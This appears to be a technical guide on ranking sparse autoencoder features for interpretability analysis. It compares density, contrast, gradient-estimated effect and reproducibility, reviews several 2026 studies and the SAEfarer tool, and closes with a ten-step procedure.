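Ranking features by density doesn't account for what happens when they fire. A feature for a rare but harmful behavior could fire on one token in 10 million. It would rank near the end of the 16,384 features, and the analyst would reach it after more than 1,300 hours of work. Yet it would fire about 100 times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens daily.

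Firing density is somewhat related to a feature's influence, but its moderate correlation with steering strength in the chest X-ray study doesn't justify ignoring all rare features.

### Contrast between two sets of inputs

Ranking by contrast orders features by the difference between their firing rates on two sets of inputs. A feature that fires in 40% of fraudulent requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones would rank near the top, no matter how rare fraud is in the corpus. This method requires labels for the inputs but not for the features.

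The comparison inputs need to resemble the others in topic, length and style, or the top-ranked features will reflect those differences instead. If the analyst also tests 16,384 unrelated features and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each, about 819 will seem to differ by chance. That is more than the whole budget, so it is better to rank the features on half of the inputs and repeat the comparison on the other half.

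Even a real contrast doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the model's answer depends only on the first. Both predict the answer perfectly, but changing the second doesn't affect it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Two models can behave identically on every observed input and still respond differently when someone changes an activation in a direction in which it never varied across those inputs. Correlations, differences between group averages and the weights of a linear probe depend only on the observed inputs, so in general they can't determine what an intervention will do.

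In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational score had selected 39 features for this kind of task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

### Effect on the output

Guo and colleagues recommend ranking by estimated effect instead. The gradient of the output shows how much the answer would change for a small change in the activations. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation vector, so if $F$ is the output, the estimated effect is

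$$\Delta F_i \approx -f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

If the feature fires on several tokens, the analyst adds the estimates. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all the features on a prompt. The analyst should multiply activation by gradient for each prompt before averaging. For a feature that fires rarely, multiplying the average activation by the average gradient can be badly wrong, because the gradient may be unusual on the prompts where the feature fires.

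Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features that fired earlier in the prompt, and the researchers counted predictions of no change as wrong.

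Sets of up to 10 features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights in every combination of model and task. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference between group averages, the method closest to ranking by contrast. However, the gradient becomes unreliable for large changes, such as steering a feature at five times its highest observed activation.

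Contrast and effect work well in sequence. Contrast can narrow 16,384 features to a few hundred candidates, and the gradient can then rank them by estimated effect. The analyst should still remove the top features one at a time to confirm their effects.

When there are no suitable prompts, the weights alone give a rough idea of a feature's effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies each decoder direction by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens it promotes. A feature is flagged if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens and its top tokens have similar spellings and, to the model, similar meanings. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last.

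To check this, Liu and Deng removed flagged features and measured the change in the score of each one's top token. The change was larger for the flagged feature than for an unflagged feature of matched size in 88% to 100% of pairs. This confirms that the weights predict effects on particular tokens, but it doesn't rank features by total influence. A feature that mainly changes where the next layer attends may have a large influence without promoting any recognizable group of tokens.

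### Reappearance in another training run

A feature that reappears in a retrained dictionary is less likely to be an accident of training. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two one-layer models trained from different random seeds. A typical feature in one dictionary had an activation correlation of 0.72 with the closest feature in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Agreement is lower under stricter tests. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and matched each dictionary's features one to one with those of a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature has a counterpart if both matchings give it the same partner, and it counts as recovered only if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table gives their results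 for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Batch top-k: has a counterpart | Batch top-k: recovered | ReLU: has a counterpart | ReLU: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to that of the full dictionary even with much less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual features are stable. A feature having a counterpart is also weak evidence of stability, because the counterpart of one feature for medical topics was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

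These percentages might be lower with a new random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

Reproducibility is better as a check than as a ranking. It requires a second training run, and because rare features tend to be less reproducible, ranking by it would put many of the features that already rank low by density at the end of the list. A feature with no match in the second dictionary may still be meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which unstable features carried little information individually but clustered in subspaces that did reappear. If the members of a family don't match, the analyst can therefore check whether the other dictionary has features that span the same directions.

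| Ranking | What it requires | What it favors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | A text sample | Features active on ordinary text | Puts rare but important features last |
| Contrast | Two labeled sets of inputs | Features that distinguish the sets | The model may not use them |
| Effect | Prompts and a chosen output | Features that change the output | Depends on the prompts and the size of the change |
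| Reproducibility | A second dictionary | Features that don't depend on one training run | Tends to neglect rare features |

### How SAEfarer ranks features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories. SAEfarer combines a type of density with a ranking by relevance. In the main example, the model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and the autoencoder has a dictionary of 6,144 features, with eight active per token.

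The tool has a table with one row per feature. One column shows the activation rate, the share of articles in which the feature fires on at least one token. Another shows the model's error rate on those articles. The user can also rank features by a particular kind of mistake, such as the share of a feature's articles that the model labels as business when they are about science and technology.

The two columns should be read together. A feature that fires in four articles, two of them misclassified, has an error rate of 50%. Sorting by error rate alone would rank it above a feature with 600 errors in 2,000 articles (30%), although the second is much stronger evidence of a pattern.

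Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability. Each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model. The students generally found the rankings helpful, but didn't find it obvious how to rank by error rate. They gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". With five participants and no other tool for comparison, the test shows only that the approach is usable.

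Several students wanted to work with groups of features. One asked to find related features and see when they fire together, and another wanted groups that fire together and correlate with errors. SAEfarer treats each feature separately, so families of related features would be a natural addition. Students also asked to see whole articles, because a short excerpt didn't always show whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official category was wrong.

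The rankings count a weak firing the same as a strong one, which can mix different concepts. One feature fires strongly on nuclear weapons and weakly on international conflict in general, so its error rate may mostly reflect the broader topic. Kerrigan and colleagues also note that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A feature with a high error rate may just mark difficult articles.

### A procedure that combines the signals

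For a language model and a specific task, the steps could go in this order:

1. Write down the task and the output that matters, and collect inputs with and without the behavior. Have someone else look for differences between the two sets in topic, length or format.
2. Choose a dictionary by trying at least two sizes on the task. Confirm that the larger one improves the result enough to justify the extra features.
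3. Measure firing density. Put dense, dead and ultra-rare features on separate lists, and record the sample size so that nobody mistakes a silent feature for a useless one.
4. Build families from co-firing and decoder similarity. Repeat the co-firing counts on a different kind of text to see which links survive.
5. Rank the features by contrast, including the rare ones that fire on the task inputs. Repeat the ranking on inputs that played no part in the first one.
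6. Put the best few hundred in order of estimated effect. Remove the top features one at a time and compare the real changes with the estimates.
7. Label the families that contain the top features, and open each one only as far as the stopping rule requires. Score the label on each member separately.
8. If a feature or family will serve as a detector, generate new examples of the concept and measure its sensitivity. Read the examples it misses to find out whether another feature has absorbed them.
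9. If a conclusion depends on one particular feature, look for it in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. If it has no match, look for the family's directions instead.
10. Keep about a tenth of the budget for features chosen at random from the rest of the dictionary, and use them to estimate what the rankings missed.

Although the random sample can reveal a serious gap, it can't rule one out. If none of 50 randomly chosen features is relevant, probably fewer than 6% of the rest are relevant, but in a dictionary of 16,384 that could still be more than 900 features. For a harmful behavior, it is therefore worth collecting more examples and repeating the contrast before using more of the budget on random features.
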